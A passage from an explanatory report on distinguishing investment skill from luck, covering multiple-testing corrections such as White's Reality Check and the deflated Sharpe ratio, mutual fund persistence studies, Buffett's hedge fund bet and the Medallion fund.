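| Can predict rather more | 18.3 | 6.8% | 31.7% |
| Cares only about coming first | −6.8 | 1.9% | 8.8% |

The team in the third row has an expected score almost double that of a team that holds everything, but it still misses the top ten about 85% of the time. An investor who hired only from the top ten would usually reject it.

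The team in the last row has no skill and the worst expected score. It comes first more often than the skilled team in the third row because it bets mostly on falling prices while its rivals bet mostly on rising ones. If prices fall, it moves ahead of them all and then copies them to protect its lead, but if prices rise, it usually ends up near the bottom. The real contest fits this pattern. Teams that bet more on rising prices than the median team did took only one of the 25 top-five places across the four quarters and the full year.

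Skill might be easier to find in venture capital, since investors in young companies study a few firms closely. Knicker, Bouchaud and Benzaquen (2026), in *Do Venture Capitalists Beat Random Allocation?*, studied 8,249 investors and 26,522 start-ups. They replaced each company in an investor's portfolio with a random one from the same year, industry and region, and repeated this 1,000 times.

The real portfolios were no more likely than the random ones to achieve very high returns. When both sets were ranked by return, the top real investors did no better than the random portfolios typically did at the same rank, and generally did a little worse. The only hint of skill was among the worst results, where portfolios in which every company failed to raise more money were about two percentage points less common among the real portfolios than among the random ones.

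Knicker and colleagues didn't know what the start-ups were worth. They measured success by how much a company raised in its next funding round compared with the current one, and counted a company as zero if it raised nothing within three years, even if it no longer needed the money. They also drew the random companies from deals that venture capitalists had actually made, so on average the real and random portfolios had to match. The study therefore can't show whether venture capitalists as a group choose better companies than an outsider would, or whether some of them are good at choosing industries. It does suggest that a famous investor's best year is little evidence that she chooses companies better than her rivals.

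### How long it takes to recognise one good strategy

The forecaster in the first section predicted 80% of booms and slumps correctly. Suppose she has a hundred neighbours who predict by tossing a coin. After ten years she will typically have been right eight times, but five or six of the neighbours will have done at least as well. Even with her enormous skill, it takes about 20 years before she can expect to have the best record in town.

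More realistic levels of skill take longer to detect. For example, a strategy named before anyone has seen its results might have an edge of 2% a year and a tracking error of 5%. The number of years of results needed depends on what the record is used for.

The least demanding task is to predict the strategy's lead next year. An investor could predict either the average lead so far or no lead. Next year's luck has a variance of 5² = 25, which adds equally to the expected squared error of both predictions. Predicting no lead also misses the true edge, which adds 2² = 4. Predicting the past average instead adds the variance of that average, which is 25/T after T years. The past average is therefore the better prediction only when 25/T is less than 4, or after 6.25 years.

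This is an example of what Weba calls the critical relation. A past trend predicts worse than assuming no trend until the number of years exceeds (volatility ÷ trend)². Weba proved that this holds however far ahead the investor is predicting, and even if prices sometimes jump, provided that movements in different periods are independent. He also notes that the estimate of the trend depends only on the first and last prices, so studying the prices in between adds nothing. An investor can't check whether she has waited long enough, because the answer depends on the edge she is trying to find. If the edge is 1% instead of 2%, she needs 25 years.

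Showing that a strategy has an edge at all is harder. Researchers usually calculate a t-statistic, which is the average lead divided by its standard error (the typical size of the error in that average). By convention, they take the lead seriously only if the t-statistic is at least about 2 (more precisely 1.96), a level that a strategy without any edge reaches only 2.5% of the time. The t-statistic also equals the average lead per period divided by the standard deviation of the lead, multiplied by the square root of the number of periods (Benhamou, Saltiel and colleagues, 2019, *Testing Sharpe ratio*). Here that is 0.4 × √T, where T is the number of years, so it reaches 2 after 25 years.

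Even then the investor has only about an even chance of a t-statistic above 1.96, because luck is as likely to lower the figure as to raise it. For an 80% chance, she needs an expected t-statistic of 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80, which takes 49 years.

She needs even stronger evidence if she found the strategy by searching through 1,000 candidates. With a threshold of 1.96, about 25 worthless strategies would pass. To keep the chance of any false alarm at 5%, she can allow each candidate only a 0.005% chance of passing by luck, which requires a t-statistic of 3.89. The expected t-statistic reaches that level after about 95 years.

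| Years of results | Expected t-statistic | Chance that the strategy is behind its benchmark | Chance of passing 1.96 | Chance of passing 3.89 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.9 | 19% | 14% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.3 | 10% | 24% | 0.4% |
| 25 | 2.0 | 2% | 52% | 3% |
| 49 | 2.8 | 0.3% | 80% | 14% |
| 95 | 3.9 | less than 0.01% | 97% | 50% |
| 140 | 4.7 | less than 0.01% | 99.7% | 80% |

Checking the results more often doesn't help tell skill from luck. Daily data give more observations, but the edge in each one is much smaller relative to luck, and the two effects cancel exactly.

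Daily or monthly data can even mislead. If good months tend to follow good months, the usual method of converting monthly tracking error to a yearly figure gives too small a number. By the formula of Benhamou and colleagues, a correlation of 0.2 between one month and the next would turn an apparent 5% tracking error into a true 6%, and the 25-year wait into 36 years. (Their accompanying text states the direction of this error the wrong way round.)

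The waiting time depends on the size of the edge relative to the tracking error. A strategy with a 2% edge and a tracking error of only 2% has an 80% chance of passing after about eight years. Halving the edge quadruples the waiting time. The wait is much longer for single shares. Altria returned 16.5% a year over the century, and Vulcan Materials, which makes crushed stone, returned 14.0%. If the gap between two such shares swings by 30% a year, it would take about 576 years for a true difference of 2.5 points to produce an expected t-statistic of 2.

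These figures all assume that the edge stays constant. Few managers work for 49 years, and a strategy that works usually attracts imitators long before then. Most investors will therefore never have enough evidence to judge a particular strategy, so researchers who study funds pool thousands of records.

A short record can also make a strategy with no edge look skilled and hide the edge of one that has it. If 50 strategies out of 1,000 have a 2% edge and the rest have none, about 7 of the 50 will pass the 1.96 test after five years, along with about 24 of the other 950. Fewer than a quarter of the strategies that pass have an edge, and about 43 of the 50 with an edge fail. The strategy with the best record has an edge only about four times in ten.

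### White's Reality Check

Raising the threshold to 3.89 is a crude way to allow for a search through 1,000 strategies, because it ignores any similarity between them. If 900 of them are minor variations on one rule, the investor has really tried only about a hundred different strategies, and the threshold for recognizing a true edge is higher than it needs to be.

White, an econometrician, designed a test that measures the overlap from the data. Its null hypothesis, the claim the evidence has to overturn, is that even the best strategy in the search is no better than the benchmark.

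1. For each strategy, work out its lead over the benchmark on every day of the record, and average it. Keep the largest average.
2. Build an artificial history of the same length by drawing days at random from the real one, with repeats allowed. Draw them in runs of consecutive days, so that the artificial history keeps any tendency for one day to resemble the next. Use the same days for every strategy.
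3. Work out each strategy's average lead in the artificial history, and subtract its average lead in the real one. The strategies still swing as much as before and still move together as before, but on average none of them has an edge.
4. Keep the largest of these adjusted leads. This is how far ahead the best strategy came in a world where no strategy was any good.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 at least 500 times. The p-value is the share of artificial histories in which the luckiest strategy did better than the real winner did in the real history.

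The shared days in step 2 account for the overlap between strategies. Nearly identical strategies get nearly identical results in every artificial history, so together they are hardly more likely to produce a lucky winner than one of them alone.

White tried this on daily returns of the S&P 500. He built 3,654 forecasting models, each using three of 29 indicators of the kind traders read off price charts, and tested them on 758 days between 1991 and 1994. The best model correctly predicted whether the market would rise or fall on 54.7% of days, against 50.8% for a benchmark that used only the market's past average. If he had tried only that model, its p-value would have been 0.0036, which most researchers would consider strong evidence. The Reality Check gave 0.204, meaning that about one such search in five would produce a winner that good by luck.

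The simplest correction for a search multiplies the p-value by the number of attempts. That would have given 0.0036 × 3,654, or about 13, which amounts to no evidence. The Reality Check made a smaller correction because the models overlapped so much. White also found that adding more models raised the p-value only gradually, so a long search doesn't necessarily hide a real discovery.

A high p-value from the Reality Check doesn't show that all the strategies are worthless, since the record may just be too short. A low one is evidence that the best strategy had an edge during the period tested, but not of how large the edge was or whether it will last. The test also has to include every strategy that anybody tried on the same data. White designed the calculation so that researchers in different places could continue one another's searches by passing on a few numbers, but they would all have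 to cooperate.

#### Hansen's refinement

The Reality Check can also miss a real edge when the search includes poor or very volatile strategies. Suppose the best of 1,000 independent strategies leads by 9 points a year over five years, which gives it a p-value of about 3%. Adding one strategy with a tracking error of 40% raises that p-value to about 33%, because the new strategy swings so much that it often has the largest adjusted lead in step 4. Adding 9,000 ordinary strategies that trail their benchmark badly instead raises it to about 25%, because step 3 treats them as if they had matched the benchmark, which gives them 9,000 more chances to be lucky.

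In 2005 the economist Peter Reinhard Hansen published a version that deals with both problems. He divides each strategy's lead by its standard error, so that a volatile strategy no longer wins just because it is volatile. He also stops treating clearly inferior strategies as level with the benchmark. With five years of daily data, these are the strategies that trail it by more than about two standard errors. They keep their poor averages in the artificial histories, so they hardly ever come first.

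Hansen's test still assumes that extreme returns are not too common. *Heavy Tails and Predictive Ability Testing* (2026) adapts it to data with infinite variance, though the adapted test may be less able to detect a real difference. Like White's test, Hansen's checks only whether the best strategy beats the benchmark. Joseph Romano and Michael Wolf published a stepwise method, also in 2005, for finding all the strategies that do.

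### Which strategies could be the best?

Sometimes an investor has no obvious benchmark and wants to know which of several strategies is best. In 2011 Hansen, Asger Lunde and James Nason proposed a method for this called the model confidence set. *Electricity Market Predictability* (2025), which uses it to compare forecasts of electricity prices, describes the result as the set of models that the data can't rule out as the best.

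The procedure starts with all the candidates and tests whether they could be equally good. If the test rejects this, the researcher removes the worst candidate and tests the rest again, stopping when the remaining candidates could plausibly be equal. With a 5% threshold and enough data, the final set contains the best candidate at least 95% of the time.

The less informative the data, the larger the set. In the M6 competition, an extreme case, Staněk's test found no sign that the 163 teams differed, so a confidence set that used his test would keep all of them. A strategy in the set isn't necessarily good, since the best of ten bad strategies belongs in it too. An investor who wants to know whether the index fund could still be the best choice can include it among the candidates.

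### The deflated Sharpe ratio

White's method needs the daily results of every strategy in the search. In 2014, David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado published a shortcut that needs only the winner's results and a few facts about the search. It applies to the Sharpe ratio, which is a strategy's average return above cash divided by the standard deviation of that excess return.

Their idea is to compare the winner's Sharpe ratio (SR) with the one that the best of N worthless strategies would be expected to reach (SR₀), instead of with zero. SR₀ comes from the expected-maximum formula at the start of this section, with s as the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios across all the trials. The deflated Sharpe ratio is then

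Φ[(SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) ÷ √(1 − skew × SR + (kurt − 1)/4 × SR²)].

T is the number of periods, such as days, that the ratio covers, and Φ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. The second square root adjusts for returns that don't follow a bell curve. Skew is negative when big losses are more common than big gains, and kurt is high when extreme returns are common. Negative skew and high kurt both make the ratio less reliable. Researchers usually want a result of at least 0.95.

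Correcting for the number of strategies tried can make a large difference. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) evaluated trading strategies on 139 days of results after 545 trials. Over so short a period, the best of 545 worthless strategies would be expected to reach a Sharpe ratio of 0.26 a day, or about 4.1 a year. None of the study's strategies came close. *From Cointegration to Out-of-Sample Failure* (2026) tried 901 versions of a rule for trading PepsiCo shares against Coca-Cola shares, and the best scored 0.423, well within the range that luck could produce.

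The score is reliable only if its inputs are. *Learning low-frequency temporal patterns for quantitative trading* (2020) points out that researchers seldom record how many trials they ran, and that it is hard to say how many were independent. One remedy is to group similar trials and count the groups. *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026) describes a system in which every strategy the AI agents propose must go through a single testing program, which logs it automatically.

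Scores can also be miscalculated. *Machine Learning Enhanced Multi-Factor Quantitative Trading* (2025) reports a score of 0.978 for a system that trades Chinese shares and was chosen after about 50 attempts. But the paper's stated inputs are a yearly Sharpe ratio of 1.63, a Sharpe ratio threshold of 0.93 and 756 days, for which the formula gives about 0.88, and that would not pass.

The same paper warns that the method can't correct an error that affects every trial equally. The neural network in the section on long-run winners is an example, because it beat a "market" made up only of technology companies already known to have succeeded. Correcting for the number of versions tried doesn't remove an advantage that all of them share.

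### How good is the winner really?

An investor who has already chosen the strategy with the best record may care more about how large its edge is than whether it is above zero. The record overstates the edge, because a strategy is most likely to come first when it has been lucky. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026) explains why the usual 95% confidence interval, roughly the observed lead plus or minus two standard errors, contains the true edge less than 95% of the time for a strategy chosen this way. For the best of our 1,000 worthless strategies, the interval would run from about 2.9 to 11.6 points a year, although the true edge is zero. *Post Selection Estimation of Sharpe Ratios* (2026) considers the same problem for Sharpe ratios and notes that the strategy with the highest observed ratio may not have the highest true ratio.

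Isaiah Andrews, Toru Kitagawa and Adam McCloskey developed methods for this in their 2024 paper "Inference on Winners". One is to find the true edge that would make the winner's lead unremarkable among results good enough to beat the runner-up. Below is the result for a winner that leads by 5 points a year over five years, with the same 5% tracking error as before.

| Runner-up's lead | Corrected estimate of the winner's edge |
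|---|---|
| 0 points | 5.0 points |
| 3 points | 4.1 points |
| 4 points | 2.2 points |
| 4.8 points | −12 points |

If the winner is far ahead, coming first took little luck and the estimate barely changes. The correction grows quickly as the contest gets closer. In the last row, the winner's margin is so small that it contains almost no information about its edge. The corrected estimate there, a loss of 12 points a year, is therefore not credible, and its confidence interval is enormous.

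Andrews and his colleagues therefore also proposed a hybrid. *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024) describes it as using the correction above when there is a clear winner, and otherwise a wider interval designed to hold for all the candidates at once. The hybrid's intervals still contain the true edge 95% of the time across all contests, but they are no longer guaranteed to do so 95% of the time in contests that a particular strategy wins.

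*Valuing Winners* (2026) found in simulations that the hybrid's intervals were wider than they needed to be. In *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026) obtained shorter intervals by choosing the winner partly at random, so that the best record is the most likely to be chosen but isn't certain to be. They had in mind clinical trials and rankings of AI models, where a researcher can accept a slightly worse choice in exchange for a better estimate, though an investor might not want to.

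None of these methods improves the winner or lengthens a short record. The simplest alternative is to pick the winner on one stretch of data and measure its edge on a later one. The later results played no part in the choice, so the ordinary confidence interval is valid again. But the test then takes as long as it would for a strategy named beforehand. If the edge is 2% and the tracking error 5%, an investor has to wait another 49 years for an 80% chance of detecting it.

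## Has anyone picked the winners in advance?

Because single funds have short records, researchers test many funds at once. They choose funds by a rule that uses only what investors knew at the time, then track how the group performs. If the group beats its benchmark by more than luck would allow, the rule identified funds with an edge. An investor benefits only if she can buy those funds and if fees and trading costs don't use up the gain.

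### Buying last year's best funds

The simplest rule is to buy the funds that did best last year. *On Persistence in Mutual Fund Performance* (Carhart, 1997) tested it on 1,892 American share funds between 1962 and 1993. The sample included funds that had closed by the end, almost a third of the total, because a list of survivors leaves out many of the failures.

Each January he sorted the funds into ten groups by their return in the previous year, held each group for a year, and sorted again. The top group went on to beat the bottom one by about 8 percentage points a year. It also beat the market by 2.6 points a year, after adjusting for how strongly its funds moved with the market.

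Carhart then used a stricter benchmark, a mixture of four portfolios that can be built without judging individual companies. One is the whole market. The others bet on small companies against large ones, on cheap companies against expensive ones, and on shares that rose most in the past year against shares that rose least. The last bet profits from momentum, the tendency of recent winners to keep rising for some months. The top group trailed this mixture by 1.4 percentage points a year.

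Momentum accounted for almost half of the gap between the top and bottom groups. Carhart concluded that most top funds benefited from it by chance, because they happened to own the previous year's rising shares, which kept rising for a while. Funds that seemed to be following momentum on purpose did worse after costs, because the strategy requires constant trading. He estimated that each trade cost about 0.95% of its value.

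The bottom group trailed the mixture by 4.8 points a year, and its higher fees and heavier trading explained only part of the shortfall. So past returns did identify some bad funds in advance. Investors can use this only to avoid those funds, since they can't sell mutual funds short.

James Choi, who ran the experiment with the four index funds, later checked with Zhao whether the rule still worked. In *Did Mutual Fund Return Persistence Persist?* (2020), they reproduced Carhart's results for the period Carhart had studied, then repeated the test on the following 25 years.

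| Percentage points a year | Carhart, 1963–1993 | Choi and Zhao, 1963–1993 | Choi and Zhao, 1994–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top group's return minus bottom group's | 8.0 | 9.0 | 3.2 |
| Top group's edge, allowing for market risk only | 2.6 | 4.0 | −0.5 |
| Top group's edge against the four portfolios | −1.4 | −0.5 | −2.3 |
| Bottom group's edge against the four portfolios | −4.8 | −3.4 | −1.9 |

The 3.2-point gap in the last column is small enough to be luck. Choi and Zhao found that momentum and cheap shares earned less after 1993, that the winning funds relied on them less, and that the winners also did worse against the four portfolios. Even in Carhart's period, most of the evidence came from before 1980. So a saver who learned about the pattern from Carhart's paper and bought last year's best funds would probably have done no better than with an index fund.

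### Staying in the top half

S&P, which publishes the SPIVA scorecards, also reports each year how many successful funds remain successful. The latest report, *U.S. Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2025* by Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues, counts how many of the large-company funds in the top half of their category in 2021 stayed there in every later year. It does the same for funds in the top half in 2023.

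| Share still in the top half | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected by chance | 50% | 25% | 12.5% | 6.25% |
| 334 funds from 2021 | 58.7% | 6.9% | 5.1% | 4.5% |
| 338 funds from 2023 | 82.0% | 49.4% | – | – |

Neither figure reliably shows whether success comes from luck or skill. S&P treats the 4.5% as evidence that success tends to come from luck, but by the same reasoning the 49.4% would be evidence of skill.

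Even a skilled manager would find it very hard to pass a test that requires four more good years. A fund with an edge of 2% a year and a tracking error of 5% beats its benchmark in about 65.5% of years, so its chance of doing so four years in a row is only 18%. For an 80% chance, it would need an edge of about 8% a year. Suppose 5% of the funds had a 2% edge over the typical fund and the rest had none. Then about 7% of the 2021 group, 23 or 24 funds, would be expected to last four years, compared with 21 by chance. Only 15 did. Even if the funds' results were independent, luck alone would commonly move the count by four or five in either direction.

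The funds' results aren't independent. In the table, 196 of the 334 funds from 2021 were still in the top half after 2022, but only 23 were after 2023. Most of those 23 stayed there for the next two years, so 2023 alone decided nearly the whole result. Shares in fast-growing companies fell much further than cheap shares in 2022 and led the recovery in 2023, so many funds probably dropped out because of the kind of shares they held. Fast-growing companies also led in 2024 and 2025, which would help explain why so many of the 2023 winners kept winning.

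Comparing one five-year period with the next gives similar results. S&P says that half of the winners from 2016–2020 would be in the top half again in 2021–2025 by chance, and that far fewer were. But it counts funds that closed or changed their style as failures to repeat. Leaving those funds out gives a fairer comparison with chance.

| Funds still in the same category after both periods | Earlier winners in the top half, 2021–2025 | Earlier losers in the top half, 2021–2025 |
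|---|---|---|
| Large companies | 53% | 42% |
| Medium-sized companies | 11% | 83% |
| Small companies | 20% | 82% |
| Bonds from riskier borrowers | 64% | 36% |

Among small-company funds, an investor would have done far better by choosing the earlier losers than the earlier winners. A change in which shares did well is a more likely cause than most of the good managers becoming bad at the start of 2021. Riskier-bond funds give the best evidence of lasting differences. Of the 38 in the top quarter in the first period, 18 were in the top quarter again in the second, about twice as many as chance would give. But those funds may simply have taken more risk in both periods.

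*The Limits of Performance Persistence*, from the investment newsletter Genuine Impact, points out that S&P's tables rank funds against one another, not against an index. In 2025, 79% of large-company funds trailed the S&P 500, so most funds in the top half must have trailed it too.

The evidence on European funds is also mixed. Edwards, Di Gioia and Smith report in *Europe Persistence Scorecard* that only 16% of 408 successful global share funds repeated their success over the next five years. But consecutive good years were more common than chance would produce, and the researchers suggest that managers who favoured recently successful shares may have benefited from a strong period for momentum.

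### Real funds against funds without skill

Some researchers use funds' whole records, rather than following winners forward, to test whether more funds excel than luck would produce. In *Can Mutual Fund "Stars" Really Pick Stocks?*, Kosowski, Timmermann and colleagues (2005) studied 1,788 American share funds that existed for at least five years between 1975 and 2002. White was one of the researchers, and as in his Reality Check, they reshuffled each fund's unexplained gains and losses to build artificial records in which no fund had a true edge.

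About 9 funds in the artificial data had an apparent edge above 10% a year, compared with 29 in the real data. Kosowski and colleagues estimated that half of the funds with an apparent edge above 7% a year had skill and the rest were lucky. They concluded that a sizeable minority of managers picked shares well enough to more than cover their costs. Most of these managers ran growth funds, and the evidence was stronger before 1990.

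Fama and French (2010), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, repeated the exercise with 10,000 simulations of funds from 1984 to 2006 and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. Few real funds seemed to have enough skill to cover their costs. Before fund expenses, though, there appeared to be both good and bad managers. The data fitted a bell curve of managers' true skill, centred on zero with a standard deviation of about 1.25% of return a year.

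That spread shows how skill can exist without being of much use to a saver. If expenses were 1% a year for every fund, about a fifth of the funds on that bell curve would still have an edge after expenses, but it would average only 0.7%. With a 5% tracking error, such a fund would need about 200 years of results to reach an expected t-statistic of 2. (Fama and French's direct test of returns after costs suggests that a fifth is too generous.)

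#### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies used much of the same data, so their results must have differed largely because of their methods. Kosowski and colleagues reshuffled each fund's results separately and required 60 months of results. Fama and French drew the same months for every fund, which preserves funds' tendency to have good and bad months together, but they accepted funds with as few as eight months of results.

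Harvey and Liu (2022), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, tested both methods on artificial markets in which they chose which funds were skilled. When no fund had skill, Kosowski's method should have wrongly found it 5% of the time, but it did so between 8.5% and 23% of the time, depending on which of the best results the researcher looked at.

Fama and French's method had the opposite fault and often missed real skill. Harvey and Liu tested it by giving 5% of the funds an edge equal to three quarters of their yearly tracking error, which is far more skill than most managers are likely to have. Over five years, the method detected skill in the group at most 15% of the time, using a threshold that would raise a false alarm 10% of the time if no fund were skilled. Short records caused the problem. Random drawing might turn a fund's 23 months of results into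 an artificial record of only 11, and very short records often produce enormous t-statistics by chance, which set an unreasonably high bar for the real funds.

Requiring 60 months raised the detection rate to about 22%. Using corrected methods, Harvey and Liu found that the evidence on real funds fell somewhere between the two earlier conclusions. In their artificial markets, the best apparent edge among unskilled funds was, on average, higher than the best among skilled funds. So an investor who chose the fund with the best record would often have chosen one without skill.

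Results for British funds were similarly split. *New Evidence on Mutual Fund Performance* (Blake, Caulfield and colleagues, 2017) found that the average manager couldn't beat the benchmark after fees by either method. Before fees, 95% of managers did no better than luck by one method and 100% by the other.

### How many funds have an edge?

In *False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance*, Barras, Scaillet and Wermers (2010) estimated how common skill was among 2,076 American share funds between 1975 and 2006. They divided the funds into those that more than covered their costs, those that just covered them, and those that fell short.

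Their method starts from the p-value of each fund's record. Among funds with a true edge of zero, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Among funds with a large positive or negative edge, nearly all are close to 0.

1. Count the funds with p-values above a high threshold such as 0.6. Nearly all of them should be zero-edge funds.
2. Suppose they make up 30% of all funds. They cover only 40% of the range from 0 to 1, so the zero-edge funds must make up 0.30/0.40 = 75% of the total.
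3. Count the funds that look significantly good, meaning that their t-statistic is above 1.65. Suppose this is 5.6% of all funds.
4. A zero-edge fund passes that test by luck 5% of the time, so 75% × 5% = 3.75% of all funds are lucky ones.
5. Subtract them. About 1.85% of all funds pass and have a real edge.

Applying the method to the real funds, Barras and colleagues estimated that 75.4% had zero edge after costs, 24.0% had a negative edge, and 0.6% had a positive one. They couldn't distinguish the 0.6% from zero. The positive share had been 14.4% in early 1990. Before expenses, 9.6% of funds had a positive edge over the whole period, so managers' fees took nearly all of what their skill earned, much as Berk and Green's theory predicts.

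They also tried to pick winners. Every January from 1980 to 2006 they bought the funds with the best records, and required stronger records in years when they estimated that many of the leaders were lucky. They beat Carhart's four portfolios by 1.45% a year, more than luck would easily explain. This is some of the better evidence that a rule could have found good funds in advance, at least while there were still enough of them. Such a rule works better when the skilled funds have a larger edge. In one of their illustrations, 2% of funds are skilled, and the investor buys every fund with a t-statistic above 1.96. She gains 1.8% a year if the skilled funds have an edge of 3.8%, but only 0.45% if their edge is half as large.

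#### The objection that the method can't see small edges

The first step of the method assumes that funds with an edge hardly ever have high p-values. Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou (2019), in *Reassessing False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance*, argued that this is false for real funds, whose records are short and noisy. In their simulations, the method wrongly put 90% of funds with an edge of plus or minus 1% a year in the zero group, along with 65% of those with an edge of 2% and 30% of those with 3.5%.

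Barras and colleagues had also tested the method by simulation, but they gave every fund 384 months of results, while the average real fund has about 150. Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou point out that adding more funds doesn't help, because each fund's record remains just as noisy. They found that even 200 years of data might not be enough.

They also noticed that the estimates are inconsistent. If 75% of funds just cover their expenses, at least 75% must have an edge before expenses, but the method's estimate was only about 10%.

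Barras and colleagues replied in *Reassessing false discoveries in mutual fund performance* (2020). They reproduced the critics' results, but found that reasonable changes to the assumptions made the bias much smaller and that the method performed far better on data up to 2018. The dispute casts doubt on 0.6% as an estimate of how many skilled funds exist. The figure is less doubtful as a guide to how many a saver could find, since she usually can't detect a 2% edge that the researchers' statistics miss.

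The criticism applies to other methods too. *False (and Missed) Discoveries in Financial Economics* (2020) distinguishes between hiring an unskilled manager and passing over a skilled one, and concludes that current methods lack the power to detect managers who outperform. An investor who can buy a cheap index fund instead may not mind, because she still gets the market's return if she misses a good manager, while hiring an expensive one without skill costs her the difference in fees every year.

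### Letting a computer choose the funds

A computer can analyze a fund's past returns together with its size, fees, age, trading and inflows, and look for combinations that a person would miss. Two studies published in 2023 found that this works for picking winning funds in advance.

Ron Kaniel and colleagues trained neural networks on the characteristics of American share funds. The networks separated better funds from worse ones, before and after fees, and the difference lasted more than three years. A fund's recent performance and the money flowing into it were the most useful predictors. The characteristics of the shares a fund held didn't help.

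Each year, Victor DeMiguel and colleagues used earlier data to predict which funds would do best, and bought the top tenth. The portfolio earned an edge of 2.4% a year after all costs. It contained only funds that ordinary investors could buy and didn't require short selling. If the result holds, a saver with the right software could have picked winners in advance.

The strategy may do less well in future. The test began in the early 1990s, but two of its main methods, random forests and gradient boosting, date from about 2001, so nobody could have followed the strategy in its first decade. Clues to fund performance also tend to become less useful over time. In 2021 Christopher Jones and Haitao Mo found that variables earlier researchers had used to predict fund performance lost at least half their predictive power after the original studies' data ended.

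Newer results can't yet settle the matter. If the portfolio has a true edge of 2.4% a year and a tracking error of 4%, the six years from 2021 to 2026 give an expected t-statistic of only about 1.5. *Mutual fund performance* (Mateus, Mateus and Todorovic, 2024) describes another model, which doesn't use machine learning and whose chosen winners reportedly keep outperforming for 36 months. That is encouraging, but three years is a short time when Carhart's pattern lasted for decades and then disappeared.

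### Trading signals that researchers publish

An investor can also follow a trading signal instead of choosing a manager. A signal is a fact about a company, such as its recent share return or its growth in debt, that seems to predict its future return. Researchers usually test a signal by buying the shares with the higher predicted returns and selling short those with the lower ones.

In a 2016 paper, R. David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff tracked 97 published signals. Returns were 26% lower than in the original studies once those studies' data ended, and 58% lower after publication. A signal that earned 6% a year in the study would have earned about 4.4% before publication and about 2.5% afterwards. The first drop puts a rough upper limit on how much of the original return came from researchers picking lucky results. McLean and Pontiff attributed the further drop to investors learning of the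 signal from the paper.

On this evidence, most of the signals were genuine when researchers found them. Otherwise the returns would have vanished right after the period covered by the original data. The signals held up better than winning funds typically do, but these researchers chose them with some knowledge of what had already worked.

Chen and Dim (2023), in *High-Throughput Asset Pricing*, removed that advantage by having a computer test 136,000 strategies built from accounting figures, past returns and ticker symbols, the letters that identify a share on an exchange. Each year they used only the previous 20 years of data to choose the best 1%, then recorded how those strategies did over the next year.

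To allow for luck, they shrank every strategy's past record towards zero, by an amount that depended on how widely the t-statistics varied across strategies of the same type. If strategies have no edge, the variance of their t-statistics is about 1, and the method shrinks their records almost to zero. If the variance is 4, it keeps three quarters of each record. Strategies based on ticker symbols had a variance of almost exactly 1, so the method correctly predicted that they would earn nothing.

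The best 1% of strategies earned 5.7% a year between 1983 and 2020, almost the same as the 5.9% earned by 200 published signals. A computer search that used no theory of why shares rise had picked winners in advance about as well as the leading finance journals. Choosing the strategies with the best past records worked nearly as well as the shrinkage, although those records exaggerated what the strategies would earn.

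The best 1% of strategies returned 8.17% a year until about 2005, but only 2.03% a year afterwards. Chen and Dim doubt that academic publication was the main cause, since returns also fell for thousands of strategies that were probably never published in a journal. They think the main reason was that computers and the internet spread accounting information faster. Their method didn't predict the decline because, for years, its estimates still relied partly on data from when accounts were sent on paper by post.

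An individual investor could not easily have earned even the earlier returns. About 91% of the chosen strategies used accounting figures and put equal amounts into every company, so they relied heavily on small companies, whose shares are expensive to trade and often hard to sell short. In a separate study, Andrew Chen and Mihail Velikov estimated that the average published signal could be expected to earn about 0.04% a month, or half a percent a year, after trading costs and the decline in returns.

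### Buffett's bet

In 2007 Warren Buffett bet that an S&P 500 index fund would beat a selection of hedge funds over the ten years from January 2008. Hedge funds are private funds, mostly for institutions and rich people, that may borrow heavily and bet on falling prices. Ted Seides of Protégé Partners took the other side and chose five funds of funds, which each invested in many hedge funds. The loser's stake would go to charity.

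After one year Seides was well ahead, as the index fund had lost 37% and his five funds had lost about 24% on average. By the end of 2017 the index fund had gained 126%, while his five funds had gained between 3% and 88%, averaging 36%.

The professionals did badly in the bet as a test of picking winners in advance. Seides chose five funds of funds, their managers chose among more than 100 hedge funds, and all five finished behind an index fund, which requires no such choices. Buffett estimated that fees at the two levels had taken about 60% of what the hedge funds earned. The bet doesn't rule out the existence of skilled managers, since some of those hedge funds may well have had an edge, but customers of a fund of funds could invest with such managers only by paying two sets of fees.

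One bet over one decade is also weak evidence, and the hedge funds took less risk than the index. If they behaved like a mix of 40% index fund and 60% cash, the right benchmark would have returned about 3.6% a year, only half a percentage point more than they did. Their losses in 2008 suggest an exposure nearer 65%, which would raise the benchmark to about 5.6% and the shortfall to 2.5 points. The outcome also depended on the decade. The S&P 500 lost about 9% between 2000 and 2009, including dividends, so any of the five hedge fund results would have beaten it.

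Buffett is a famous apparent winner. In 2018, Andrea Frazzini, David Kabiller and Lasse Pedersen found that his company's record resembled that of a portfolio of cheap, safe, high-quality shares, enlarged with borrowed money to about 1.7 times its size. After they allowed for this, his remaining edge was too small to distinguish from luck. An investor can copy that strategy today, but Buffett was using it decades before finance professors described it. The study therefore explains his success but doesn't show that anyone else could have identified the strategy when he began.

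### The Medallion fund

The strongest known case of a winning strategy is the Medallion fund at Renaissance Technologies, a firm founded by the mathematician James Simons. The fund uses computers to trade on small, short-lived patterns in prices. Gregory Zuckerman reported in his 2019 book *The Man Who Solved the Market* that it returned an average of 66% a year before fees and 39% after fees between 1988 and 2018. The finance professor Bradford Cornell calculated that $100 would have grown to almost $400 million before fees over those years, with no losing year.

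Medallion's Sharpe ratio before fees was about 2 a year, which gives a t-statistic of about 11 over 31 years. Among a million strategies with no edge, the best would have an expected t-statistic of only about 4.9. Outsiders can't inspect the fund's accounts, but if the reported returns are even roughly right, luck can't plausibly explain them. Medallion's record therefore makes it very hard to argue that no strategy has an edge over the index.

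An outsider would have found it hard to profit from that. At a Sharpe ratio of 2, less than four years of results would be convincing, even after allowing for a search through 1,000 funds. But Medallion's early years were less impressive. After fees it lost about 4% in 1989, its second full year, and it stopped accepting new investors in 1993. By 2005 the firm had returned the remaining outsiders' money, and since then only current and former staff and their families have been able to invest.

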